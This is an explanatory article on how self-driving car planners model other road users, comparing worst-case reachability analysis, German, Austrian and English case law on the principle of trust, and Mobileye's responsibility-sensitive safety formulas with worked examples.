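# Reasonable-behavior assumptions and worst-case reachability in autonomous driving

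## What must a self-driving car assume about other road users?

Nobody can know for certain what the drivers, riders, cyclists and pedestrians around an automated vehicle will do next. Its software must still choose a speed and a path many times a minute, and each choice is safe only relative to some assumption about what those people might do. Engineers, regulators and courts have all had to make such assumptions, but not all have made the same ones.

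Take a car driving down a city street at 50 km/h. A pedestrian is standing on the sidewalk, one meter from the strip of road that the car will pass through. If she stays where she is, the car can obviously drive on. Suppose instead that she may step out at a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, which puts her in the car's path after two thirds of a second. Give the car half a second before its brakes bite, and then a firm deceleration of 8 m/s². At a speed of v meters per second it needs 0.5v + v²/16 meters to stop. The worst moment for her to step out is when the car is 0.67v meters away, because the two would then arrive together. So the car can stop in time only if 0.5v + v²/16 is no more than 0.67v, which gives a top speed of about 2.7 m/s, a little under 10 km/h. Now let her lunge at 2.5 m/s. She is in the path after 0.4 seconds, before the brakes have begun to work, and no speed above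 zero is safe. (The sum ignores swerving and has her moving at full speed from the first instant.)

When the engineering association IEEE presented its draft standard on assumptions about other road users, it asked whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to suddenly jump sideways into the road or would rely on experience (IEEE, 2022). The published pedestrian speeds it had collected range from an average walk of 1.5 m/s to a maximum run of 12.4 m/s, roughly a champion sprinter's top speed. A designer who wants to cover everything a pedestrian could physically do has to allow for the higher speed.

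### Guarantees, probabilities and the adversary set

The ego vehicle is the automated car whose decisions are being analyzed, and road users are everyone else in traffic. One component of the ego vehicle's software predicts where road users will probably go, and another, the planner, chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed. A safety claim needs more than a prediction, because a pedestrian who will probably stay put may still step into the road. It also needs an adversary set, which is the set of road-user behaviors against which the ego vehicle must stay safe. The word "adversary" describes the method of proof and doesn't imply that road users intend harm. Whoever checks the plan imagines an opponent who always chooses the most harmful behavior in the set.

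A guarantee over the adversary set B means that for every behavior in B, the ego vehicle has a response that avoids a collision. A probability claim, such as "fewer than one collision in so many million hours", has a different form and depends on data about how often people behave in particular ways. If the guarantee holds, and the model of the car and the road behind it is accurate, a collision can happen only when somebody acts outside B, so the probability of a collision is at most the probability that somebody does. Even a correct proof is therefore of little use if people often act outside B.

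*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares testing with formal methods, which prove statements about a mathematical model. Formal methods can cover a whole space of scenarios at once if the model is suitably abstracted. Testing on sampled scenarios needs very large numbers of samples for comparable coverage, and road testing needs tens of billions of miles, a figure cited from a RAND Corporation report. But formal methods ranked last for realism, because their models match actual traffic less well than simulations or test drives do. Assumptions about other people are a large part of any such model, so a guarantee moves much of the uncertainty about traffic into the choice of B rather than removing it.

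*Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) traces the differences between existing safety methods to what each one assumes about other road users. These assumptions range from worst-case behavior to everyone continuing on a fixed course, for instance at constant velocity. For a planner in ordinary traffic, designers have three options.

A designer can assume that other road users follow every traffic rule. Pedestrians stay on the sidewalk until they may cross, oncoming drivers keep to their lane, and everyone stops at red lights. The car then has to account for only a small set of possible movements, and traffic flows, but the safety guarantee no longer holds once someone breaks a rule, for example by jaywalking.

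The opposite choice is to assume the full worst case, where the adversary set contains everything other road users could physically do, including trying to collide. The planner then keeps clear of each road user's entire reachable set, meaning every position that road user could reach within a given time. Leung and colleagues grant that this makes a guarantee robust, but they consider it unrealistic to assume that another driver will use any control input the vehicle permits, including the one most likely to cause a crash.

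The assumption of bounded reasonable conduct lies between these. The car assumes that others may be careless or break some rules, but only within stated limits. For example, the pedestrian may step off the curb at walking pace but will not sprint at the car. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a model that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, takes this approach, as does the IEEE standard with its category of "reasonably foreseeable" behavior.

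An adversary set that is too narrow leads to an ordinary collision with someone who did the thing left out. Sets that are too wide produce two less obvious failures:

- Paralysis: the ego vehicle stops, or never proceeds, because no action is safe against its adversary set.
- The aggressive defensive maneuver: the ego vehicle brakes abruptly or swerves against an action it fears, and so endangers other people, such as the driver behind.

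### The principle of trust in traffic law

Human drivers also have to decide what to assume about other road users, and courts worked out an answer long before anyone wrote planning software for cars. Lawyers in German-speaking countries call it the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, the principle of trust. In Austria's road traffic code, *§ 3 StVO 1960* (JUSLINE edition) requires road users to show constant caution and mutual consideration, but allows them to trust others to follow the rules of the road. Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH), treats this as a limit on the duty of care. The OGH (1994) described the provision as the statutory form of "permitted risk", an idea that scholars and courts had developed earlier. On that view, a driver who hit someone after relying on others to follow the rules met the duty of care, rather than breaching it and being excused.

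In Germany the principle rests on case law, and the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) cites decisions on it going back to 1954. In *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023), the BGH repeated that a road user who obeys the rules may expect others not to create danger by breaking them, as long as the visible traffic situation gives no reason to think otherwise. The court then applied this rule to a situation very similar to that of the woman on the sidewalk. A driver must keep pedestrians at the roadside in view, but need not expect an adult to try to step onto the road just in front of the car unless a sensible reading of the circumstances gives cause for doubt. So the driver may continue at 50 km/h, although she could step out at any moment.

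The facts of that case show how little it takes for a driver to lose that permission. Late one evening in June 2014, a man ran across the roadway of a bridge, which was about 12.5 meters wide with one lane each way. A car coming from his right hit him in the far lane. An expert put his speed at 12 to 18 km/h. The appeal court held that the driver had no duty to react until the man crossed the center line, since pedestrians ought to wait there for a car that is already near. The BGH overturned this ruling because it stretched the principle too far. The man was running and had not stopped, and there was no finding that he had looked toward the car. The driver therefore had to allow for his running straight on, even though this would breach his own duty to watch for traffic. The BGH sent the case back without deciding who should pay. It had to assume that the driver could see the man from his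 first step, because the appeal court had left open whether another vehicle hid him.

In that case the evidence was in plain sight, but eight months later the same court dealt with a violation that the driver could not yet see. In the BGH's *Schadensersatzanspruch einer Autofahrerin nach Verkehrsunfall im Zusammenhang mit Kollision mit Müllcontainer* (2023), a care worker drove past a refuse truck at 13 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h, leaving a gap of about 50 centimeters. A refuse collector broke the rules by pushing a large container out from behind the truck without looking, and it hit her car. The court held that she had also broken the rules, because anyone who passes a working refuse truck must expect its crew to step out suddenly and take a few careless steps into the road. A driver who has no room to leave a wider gap must go slowly enough to stop at once, and the court found 13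 km/h too fast.

The ruling assumes bounded reasonable conduct in almost the engineer's sense. The court named a type of person, place and mistake, and a rough distance, "a few steps". It also agreed with the appeal court that drivers need not anticipate every conceivable kind of misconduct. The judges acknowledged that no statute sets a rule for refuse trucks, so they based theirs on the danger that such work typically brings. Their rule does not require drivers to plan for the full worst case. Other German courts, which the BGH cited with approval, generally ask for walking pace in this situation. With half a meter of clearance instead of a meter, the calculation for the pedestrian on the sidewalk would leave no safe speed, yet no court told drivers to wait behind the truck until the crew had finished.

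The principle does not apply to some people. The Austrian paragraph lists children, people with impaired sight who carry a white cane or wear a yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, and anyone whose conspicuous behavior suggests that they cannot recognize the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. A driver must slow down and be ready to brake to exclude any danger to them. This standard is much stricter than reasonable care toward an adult. The OGH (1969) required a driver who sees children at the roadside to slow down enough to prevent an accident if they try to cross. The OGH (1970) required drivers near children walking along the edge of the road to go at close to walking pace and be constantly ready to brake, and found 40 km/h excessive.

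The scope of the exception for children is less settled. The OGH (June 1974) applied it only where the circumstances suggest that children may use the roadway, so drivers need not slow to a crawl past every house where a child might live. The OGH (November 1974) then held that drivers must always expect preschool children who are on the roadway to break the rules, since experience shows that such children quite often run across at the last moment. The official digest of the earlier ruling cites the later one with a "but compare" note. The rulings can be reconciled if the first concerns children nobody has seen and the second concerns children already on the roadway, but a planner would need a defined boundary between the two cases.

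A driver's own conduct can also rule out the principle. According to the OGH (1962), only someone who has taken the care that traffic safety demands of him may invoke it, and the BGH applies the same condition. A driver who speeds past the pedestrian cannot argue that he trusted her to stay put. The principle also applies to pedestrians, within limits. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a BGH decision under which even a pedestrian on a protected crossing may not rely blindly on drivers and must at least glance to each side.

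### The common-law version

Courts in the English-speaking world reached much the same rule through the law of negligence. California judges give juries a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025). Under it, a person may expect others to use reasonable care (and, in optional wording, to obey the law) unless that person knows or should know that they will not. The instruction applies to negligence in general, including on the road. Its notes quote a 1964 decision with the same two limits found in Germany and Austria. The rule does not protect people who fail to take ordinary care themselves, or people who would have noticed the other person's violation if they had taken such care. When the evidence could support either conclusion, the jury decides whether the defendant should have foreseen what the other person did.

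English judges have said that a prudent person guards against the negligence of others where experience shows that it is common. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson 1949*, a bus hit a pedestrian on a light-controlled crossing while another vehicle blocked the view between them. The pedestrian argued that the driver should have approached slowly enough to stop. The bus operator lost in the House of Lords, according to *Jay Walkers Not Exonerated* (1948), an article in the road transport trade paper Commercial Motor.

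Judges also warned that such duties could bring traffic to a halt. In 1950 *Commercial Motor* reported the case of a girl who was halfway over a crossing, with the light in the bus driver's favor, when she turned back and ran into the bus. Mr. Justice Humphreys found for the operator. If drivers had to wait until people who were in no danger from them had reached the pavement, he said, London traffic would have to stop. The trade paper repeated this argument from paralysis in *Safety Run Wild* (1959), objecting to a ruling that in its view obliged drivers to anticipate the folly of others and would bring main roads to a halt. The paper spoke for operators, who had an interest in the outcome, but others shared the worry. In the 1960s German jurists argued over whether to cut back or abolish the principle of trust, and whether the law could impose a duty to drive defensively at all.

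### What a planner can take from the courts

These courts do not hold to any one of the three assumptions. A driver starts by assuming that others will follow the rules, but must widen the adversary set in response to warning signs such as a running man, a child at the curb, or a refuse truck with its lights flashing. This probably applies directly to automated cars, at least in Germany, where a 2021 amendment that Zhao and colleagues quote in translation requires such vehicles to comply on their own with the traffic rules addressed to drivers.

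The legal principle of trust is hard to copy straight into software, partly because it settles only who was at fault. Under German law, the keeper of a car is liable for the danger of operating it even when the driver did nothing wrong, and avoids liability only in narrow cases, such as when a grossly negligent pedestrian was the main cause. The law can let drivers trust strangers partly because someone pays when that trust is misplaced, but a planner built on the same trust would still hit the pedestrians that trusting drivers hit.

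The other difficulty is that the planner needs its number for that gap before it reaches the truck. Three courts judged the care worker's 13 km/h and 50 centimeters afterwards, with an expert report and a known outcome, and still disagreed. The regional court held that she had driven wrongly and split the damage equally, the appeal court found no violation and left her employer with a quarter of the damage, and the BGH found a violation after all.

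## What happens if the car plans for everything others could physically do?

To cover the full worst case, a planner needs every road user's reachable set, which contains all the states that road user could be in after a given time. Engineers call it the forward reachable set when they compute it forward in time from the present. The software starts from the road user's current position and speed and applies every acceleration and steering input that physics allows. The result does not depend on what the ego vehicle does. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this set, which covers a single moment, from the reachable tube, which contains every state the road user could pass through up to that moment.

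These sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who starts from rest and can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of radius t² meters after t seconds. The radius is 1 meter after one second, 4 after two and 9 after three. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds to stop. By then the pedestrian's circle has a radius of almost 8 meters, enough to reach from the curb across many two-lane streets.

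In *Motion Safety with People*, Fraichard (2015), a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, considered the consequences of this growth for any robot that moves among people. If each person's reachable region keeps growing, it eventually covers the whole environment, so every path the robot could take runs into somebody's region. A planner that accepts only provably collision-free paths then finds none.

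Engineers usually get around this by looking only a short time ahead and recomputing often. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) reports that this has worked for finding collision-free paths but is hard to extend to situations in which drivers react to each other. Safety also comes to depend on how fast the planner can replan. Computing the reachable set instantly doesn't help if the planner is too slow to respond to a split-second threat.

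Forward sets also make the car more cautious than the danger requires. The pedestrian's circle contains positions to her left and right, but she cannot go both ways. A planner that avoids the whole circle acts as if it must choose a course now that will be safe wherever she goes, even though it will see which way she moves and can respond then.

### Working backward from the collision

The backward reachable tube accounts for that later response. In the definition that Leung and colleagues used in 2020, a state, meaning a combination of positions and speeds, belongs to the tube if the other driver has a policy (a rule for responding to whatever happens) that leads to a collision within the time horizon whatever policy the ego vehicle follows. From any state outside the tube, the ego vehicle has a policy that avoids the collision. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability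 for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, describe this as a pursuit-evasion game, with the human driver as pursuer and the automated car as evader.

To solve the game, engineers need a measure of how close a state is to disaster. They choose a function ℓ(x) of the joint state x (the positions, headings and speeds of both vehicles) that is positive when the vehicles are apart and zero or negative when they collide. The signed distance between them will do. The value V(x, t) is the lowest margin ℓ that will occur over the next |t| seconds if both sides play as well as they can, where t runs from zero back to minus the horizon. V solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, given here in the form that Leung and colleagues used in their 2022 work on learned safety concepts:

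∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max_a min_b [ ∇V · f(x, a, b) ] } = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

Here a is the ego vehicle's control (its steering and acceleration), b is the other driver's control, and f says how the joint state changes under both. The product ∇V · f is therefore the rate at which the safety margin rises or falls at this instant. The inner minimum runs over every b in the adversary set B and finds, for a given ego control, the reply that does the most damage. The outer maximum then picks the ego control for which that damage is smallest. Since the opponent's choice comes second, the opponent in effect sees the ego vehicle's move before answering it. (Li and colleagues write the two operations in the opposite order. In their model the two drivers' controls enter through separate terms, so the order makes no difference.)

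Taking the minimum with zero keeps V from rising as the horizon gets longer. A collision after two seconds therefore still counts in a five-second horizon, even if the vehicles have moved apart by the end. The tube is the set of states where V is zero or less.

A computer solves the equation in advance on a grid of states, starting from the collision states and stepping back in time. On the road, the car only looks up the stored values. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. Leung and colleagues call it notoriously demanding from about five quantities upward, and their own two-car model has seven. For Li and colleagues' five-dimensional model, it takes hours. Most such work therefore treats one pair of vehicles at a time.

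Backward tubes are less conservative than forward sets, although the opponent is equally hostile in both. Suppose two cars are side by side on a highway. If the neighbor can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s², it can cross a gap of 1.5 meters in one second, so a planner that avoids the neighbor's forward set cannot stay alongside for longer than that. In the backward calculation, the ego vehicle swerves away when the neighbor swerves toward it, so driving alongside is safe as long as the ego vehicle has the room and time to swerve.

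If the other car has no more speed, power or grip than the ego vehicle, a driver who starts far enough away can never catch the ego vehicle, so the tube stops growing at some finite size. Leung and colleagues note that the tube may grow without limit against a faster or more agile car, in which case the guarantee holds only for a chosen number of seconds.

Under these conditions a worst-case guarantee can be practical. The 2020 team fitted a full-size test car with a controller that checks V a hundred times a second. When V gets close to zero, the controller rules out any steering or acceleration that would let V fall further if the other car made the worst possible response. Otherwise it follows the planner's path as closely as it can. In the experiments, two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as at a highway entrance. The team reports that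 the automated car avoided collisions even when the other driver was careless or tried to collide with it. The car also drove about as safely as it did with a controller that switches to all-out avoidance, and more smoothly. However, the experiments involved only two cars, and the calculation assumed they had equal abilities.

Li and colleagues simulated tighter situations, at a T-intersection and in a roundabout. They compared a controller that planned for the full worst case with one that considered only the maneuver the other driver was predicted to make. Both kept the cars apart almost equally well. In five of the six test cases, the worst-case controller pushed the car further off its planned path, and in one roundabout case its largest deviation was more than twice the other controller's. In the sixth case, the prediction-based controller did worse, steering away from the other car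 toward a curb and losing its path altogether. Every prediction in the simulation was correct, which favored the prediction-based controller.

### A pedestrian and a car that cannot swerve

The backward calculation for one pedestrian and one car on a straight road fits on half a page. It includes the car's length and the time the pedestrian takes to reach full speed, both of which the calculation in the opening section ignored.

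She stands d meters from the car's path and can accelerate at 2 m/s². In t seconds she covers ½ · 2 · t² = t² meters, so she needs at least T = √d seconds to reach the path. She can also start later or run more slowly, and so arrive at any moment after that. The car is 5 meters long and travels at v meters per second. It reacts in 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s², and it can neither steer away nor speed up. Let x be the distance from its front bumper to the spot where she would cross, measured when she starts to move. The car has two ways to avoid her:

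- It can stop short of the spot if x ≥ 0.5v + v²/12.
- It can carry on and clear the spot, rear bumper included, before she gets there if x + 5 ≤ vT.

She chooses when to go, which means that she chooses x. The car is safe only if one of the two options is open at every x, so the greatest distance from which it can still clear the spot must be at least the shortest distance in which it can stop:

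vT − 5 ≥ 0.5v + v²/12

Multiplying by 12 and collecting terms gives

v² − 12(T − 0.5)v + 60 ≤ 0.

The left side is a parabola in v, with a minimum of 60 − 36(T − 0.5)² at v = 6(T − 0.5). Some speed works only if this minimum is zero or less, so T − 0.5 must be at least √(60/36), or about 1.29. Hence T is at least 1.79 seconds and d = T² is at least 3.2 meters. If she stands closer than that, at every speed there is a stretch of road where the car can neither stop in time nor get past her. At exactly 3.2 meters, only one speed works, about 7.7 m/s or 28 km/h. At that speed the car can stop in 8.9 meters and can clear the spot from up to 8.9 meters away, so the condition is just met.

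Changing speed on the approach doesn't help. To get past her, the car must go from being able to stop to being able to clear the spot, so there must be a position and speed at which it can do both. Below 3.2 meters, no such combination exists.

Driving slowly doesn't help either. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian has to be at least 4.1 meters from the car's path, because the car needs a long distance to stop. At 10 km/h, she has to be 6.4 meters away, because the car takes almost two seconds to pass any given spot and she could run into its side.

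Some of the model's simplifications favor the car, while others work against it. The model treats the pedestrian as a point who runs straight across, ignores the car's width, and assumes that the car notices her at once and brakes with full grip on a dry road. These assumptions favor the car. For example, a determined attacker could run diagonally to meet it further along. The ban on steering and speeding up works against the car, because a small swerve might avoid a collision where the lane is wide enough. The pedestrian's assumed acceleration of 2 m/s² is mild, since she would reach the car's path from 3.2 meters away at 3.6 m/s, the pace of a jogger.

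On a street without parked cars, many people on the sidewalk are within 3.2 meters of the nearest lane. A car with these limits would barely move, because it would have to stop before each person and wait for them to move away.

### Why a surrounded car has no safe action

Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua made the general argument against planning for the full worst case when they introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. But a car in the middle of a highway, surrounded by other cars, can do nothing to ensure that none of them will crash into it. Driving on any highway with more than two lanes leads to this position, so a rule against entering it, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot."

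They also consider the car in front. If the ego vehicle had to allow for infinitely hard braking, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. With the reaction time and brakes of the pedestrian example, it would need a gap of 78 meters at 100 km/h. The company's conclusion doesn't depend on its commercial interest in the more permissive assumptions it went on to propose, and Fraichard reached the same conclusion for robots among people.

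A car that could avoid each of its neighbors singly may still be unable to avoid all of them together. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) illustrates this with a robot in a trash compactor. A plate is closing in on the robot, which can escape sideways if it starts early enough. A second plate follows behind the first, slightly to one side. From some positions, the robot could dodge either plate alone, but dodging the first leaves it no time to escape the second. The set of positions from which a collision is unavoidable is therefore larger than the two plates' separate sets combined, and a planner that checks obstacles one by one will miss some of these positions.

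Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) found the same effect in single-lane traffic in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, a short paper they describe as work in progress. When the automated car followed one human-driven car, treated as an adversary, the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation gave a set of safe starting states. When they added a second adversarial human driver behind the automated car, the safe set was empty. No combination of gaps and speeds guaranteed that the car in the middle could avoid a collision, even though it had a wider acceleration range (−2 to 2) than the human-driven cars (−1.5 to 1.5).

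In the model, when the middle car brakes, it widens the gap in front exactly as fast as it narrows the gap behind, so the total space between the two human drivers depends only on them. Suppose that all three cars start at the same speed with a total of 60 meters of free road between the outer two, and that the model's acceleration bounds are in meters per second squared. If the leader brakes and the follower accelerates as hard as the bounds allow, the 60 meters are gone after 6.3 seconds whatever the middle car does, even if it has better brakes or a more powerful engine.

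Bahati and colleagues address this by replacing the follower's free choice of acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic research that calculates a driver's acceleration from their speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. The follower now eases off as it gets too close. The adversary controls only the follower's reaction time, within a fixed range, but the leading driver can still do anything within the acceleration limits. With this change, the safe set is no longer empty.

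This is a narrower adversary set, since it leaves out a follower who deliberately accelerates into the car ahead. Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that any such model will sometimes fail to capture how people drive, and that it will fit some drivers and circumstances much better than others. They also give no figures for how large the recovered safe set is. What their result establishes is that the guarantee came back only after they had assumed something about the driver behind. (Designers can also take such assumptions from traffic rules or from recorded driving.)

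### Keeping the adversary and weakening the guarantee

Another response is to leave the adversary set as it is and guarantee less. This approach grew out of a concept introduced to robotics by *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004). An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot takes. A section of LaValle's planning textbook, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two meters from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the collision. At low speeds the region of such states is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it grows dramatically with speed.

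A robot that knows how everything around it will move can compute the inevitable collision states and avoid them. It does not know how people will move, and if it allows for every possible movement, nearly every state becomes an inevitable collision state. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues observed in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that this makes a robot stop and wait too often in crowds. They instead estimated the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed if that probability was low enough. Fraichard, whose motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing," objects that this approach gives up strict guarantees altogether and only minimizes risk.

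A weaker guarantee is passive motion safety, which means that if a collision takes place, the robot will be at rest. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) worked this out in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* for a robot that can see only part of its surroundings. They replaced inevitable collision states with "braking" inevitable collision states, which match this weaker guarantee. The robot then has to look ahead only until it has stopped, so the reachable sets of the people around it have much less time to grow.

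This makes a large difference in the pedestrian example. The car comes to rest 0.5 + v/6 seconds after she starts to move, and she needs √d seconds to reach its path. If she stands 1 meter away, the car can pass her at up to 3 m/s, about 11 km/h, and still stop before she can touch it. Under the stronger guarantee, no speed was safe at that distance. She can still run into the side of the car after it has stopped.

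Others have built on the idea. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) presents a controller for a robot that drives forward along smooth curves, and proves mathematically that the robot always stops before contact. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) uses passive safety as a backstop when pedestrians do not move as the robot predicted. Fraichard also points out that if everything that moves followed the rule, there would be no collisions, because two objects at rest cannot collide. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that people try to avoid collisions too. This is another assumption about reasonable conduct, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

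Passive safety suits slow robots better than highway traffic. According to the 2016 work, if others are careless or malicious, a robot that has stopped at least keeps the impact small. That is plausible for a delivery robot among pedestrians, but a truck may hit a car standing in a fast lane at full speed. A car on a highway also can't guarantee that it will have stopped before a collision in the full worst case. With the braking assumed in the pedestrian example, a car at 100 km/h takes more than five seconds to stop, while the driver alongside needs about one second to swerve into it.

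### What worst-case analysis is still good for

Worst-case analysis remains the best way to establish whether a collision could have been avoided. This matters legally because the German road traffic act, as amended in 2021, requires a self-driving car's accident-prevention system to give human life the highest priority when harm to one interest or another is unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a car must be able to recognize when harm is unavoidable, and that it can err by bracing for impact while there is still room to escape or by looking for an escape when it should already be preparing for the crash. A backward calculation can determine when harm becomes unavoidable. It can also spare engineers from redesigning a controller to pass test scenarios in which no controller could avoid a collision.

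Zhao and colleagues argue that a controller that has run out of safe options is not at fault for damage it could not avoid. This follows only if the car did not cause the situation itself, for instance by going too fast past a line of pedestrians. The courts apply the same condition when they do not let careless drivers rely on the principle of trust.

Worst-case calculations also help designers choose hardware and speeds, because they don't require agreement on how people behave or data on how often pedestrians run into the road. In the pedestrian example, cutting the car's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.25 seconds reduces the critical distance from 3.2 to 2.4 meters. Raising the deceleration from 6 to 8 m/s² instead reduces it to 2.6 meters.

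The mathematics also works with milder assumptions about the other driver. In the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, these assumptions enter only through B, the set of controls over which the inner minimum is taken. Designers usually include everything the vehicle can physically do in B, but Leung and colleagues stress that other choices of the control sets give a family of safety concepts. If B excludes deliberate ramming, the same computation yields a smaller tube.

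## How does responsibility-sensitive safety limit what others are assumed to do?

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) assumes that other road users will stay within a few numerical limits, rather than do anything physically possible. The ego vehicle still plans for the worst they could do within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took this idea from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns one interpretation of reasonable care, which courts judge case by case, into formulas.

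A car surrounded by other cars cannot rule out being hit, so the goal of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a car that never causes an accident. The Mobileye team also wanted the car to be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

The formulas of responsibility-sensitive safety are meant to meet three requirements. They should be sound, meaning that they match how people understand the duty of care and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed them. They should be useful, meaning that they don't make a car so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. For example, a rule that let a car change lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody else had to adjust would be useless. Finally, engineers should be able to prove that a given car follows the formulas, which is hard if an innocent-looking action can lead, much later, to an accident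 that is the car's own fault.

The formulas spell out five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, and never take it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The fifth rule was added later. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must veer into the next lane, even across lane markings, unless that would cause a different collision. Earlier versions of the paper used "blame time" for the moment when a situation turns dangerous. The last version, from October 2018, mostly uses "danger threshold" and covers responsibility in a separate section, after setting out what each driver must do. The account below follows that version.

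### The safe following distance

The simplest case is a single lane in which the ego vehicle follows another car. The car in front may brake hard without warning. The ego vehicle needs a moment to react, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes. Four parameters describe this, here with illustrative values:

- ρ, the response time before the ego vehicle starts to brake: 0.5 seconds
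- a, the most that the ego vehicle may accelerate during the response time: 3 m/s²
- b_min, the least that the ego vehicle brakes after that: 5 m/s²
- b_max, the most that the car in front brakes: 8 m/s²

Let v_r be the speed of the rear car (the ego vehicle) and v_f the speed of the front car. During the response time, the ego vehicle covers at most v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop from that speed. The front car, braking as hard as the model allows, covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The ego vehicle must come to rest behind it, so the gap at the start has to be at least

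d_min = max{ 0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max) }

With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the four terms are 15, 0.4, 99.2 and 56.3 meters, which gives a safe distance of about 58 meters. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the ego vehicle would need about 115 meters. The assumption that the driver ahead will brake no harder than 8 m/s² therefore roughly halves the required gap.

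That limit, b_max, describes reasonable braking, not the hardest braking a car is capable of. Elsewhere in their paper, the Mobileye team use a car that brakes at 10 m/s². Suppose the driver in front brakes that hard, and the ego vehicle, 58 meters behind, accelerates for its full response time and then brakes at only 5 m/s². It would need about 11 more meters to stop, so it hits the stopped car at about 38 km/h. The team acknowledge that the proof fails if someone brakes harder than b_max. Raising b_max makes the model sounder, because fewer drivers will exceed it, but also makes the car more defensive. They want regulators to set the parameters, perhaps with different values for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads.

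The ego vehicle's response time matters almost as much. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 1 second, the safe distance in the example grows from 58 to 84 meters. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) apply this to cars that offload some of their computing to a remote server, which saves energy on board but adds radio delay. Their car checks the RSS distance using the longer, remote response time. If the gap is shorter than this distance but still long enough for the car's own computer, including the time needed to switch over, the situation is "guarded" and the car gets ready to take the work back. If the gap is too short even for that, the car switches back and brakes. They report that this improved safety over existing offloading methods but used the remote server less.

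The formula covers only cars moving in the same direction. If a driver going uphill lets the car roll backward into the one behind, common sense blames the driver who rolled back. When two cars approach each other in one lane, RSS expects both to brake, so the safe distance is the sum of what each needs to stop. With the parameters above, two cars approaching at 10 m/s each need about 37 meters between them. (The model lets the driver who is going the right way brake more gently, which lengthens this a little.)

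### When a situation becomes dangerous

A short gap between cars is not dangerous if they are in different lanes. RSS therefore measures every position both along the lane (longitudinal) and across it (lateral). Because these positions are relative to the lane, RSS can treat a curved road as straight.

The lateral safe distance works like the longitudinal one. Each car may accelerate sideways toward the other during the response time, and must then brake its sideways motion until none is left. Let v be a car's sideways speed toward the other car, a_lat its greatest sideways acceleration and b_lat its least sideways braking. With v_ρ = v + a_lat·ρ, the car moves sideways by

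s = ½(v + v_ρ)·ρ + v_ρ²/(2b_lat)

and for two cars that are not moving apart, the safe lateral distance is s₁ + s₂ + μ. The small margin μ is there because no car drives perfectly straight. If a_lat and b_lat are both 1 m/s² and ρ is half a second, two cars that keep to their lanes need half a meter between them, plus the margin. If one of them drifts toward the other at 1 m/s, they need 2 meters.

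Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. Two cars side by side on a highway have no longitudinal gap, but they may stay there as long as the lateral gap is large enough. RSS excludes a sudden hard swerve by the neighboring car from the behaviors it guards against, so the ego vehicle can drive in ordinary multi-lane traffic.

Once a situation is dangerous, each driver must make a proper response, which depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If the cars were already in the same lane and the gap between them shrank, the rear driver has to act. During the response time, he may do anything except accelerate at more than a. He must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If he stops before then, he must stay stopped until it is. The front driver may do anything except brake harder than b_max.

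If the cars were side by side and moved closer together, both drivers must stop their sideways motion. RSS handles cut-ins this way. Suppose a driver at 30 m/s starts to move into the ego vehicle's lane only 20 meters ahead of it. The longitudinal gap is already far below 58 meters, so the situation becomes dangerous when the lateral gap gets too small, and the driver must then stop moving across. If he continues and the ego vehicle hits him from behind, he is responsible. The fifth rule still requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash if it can.

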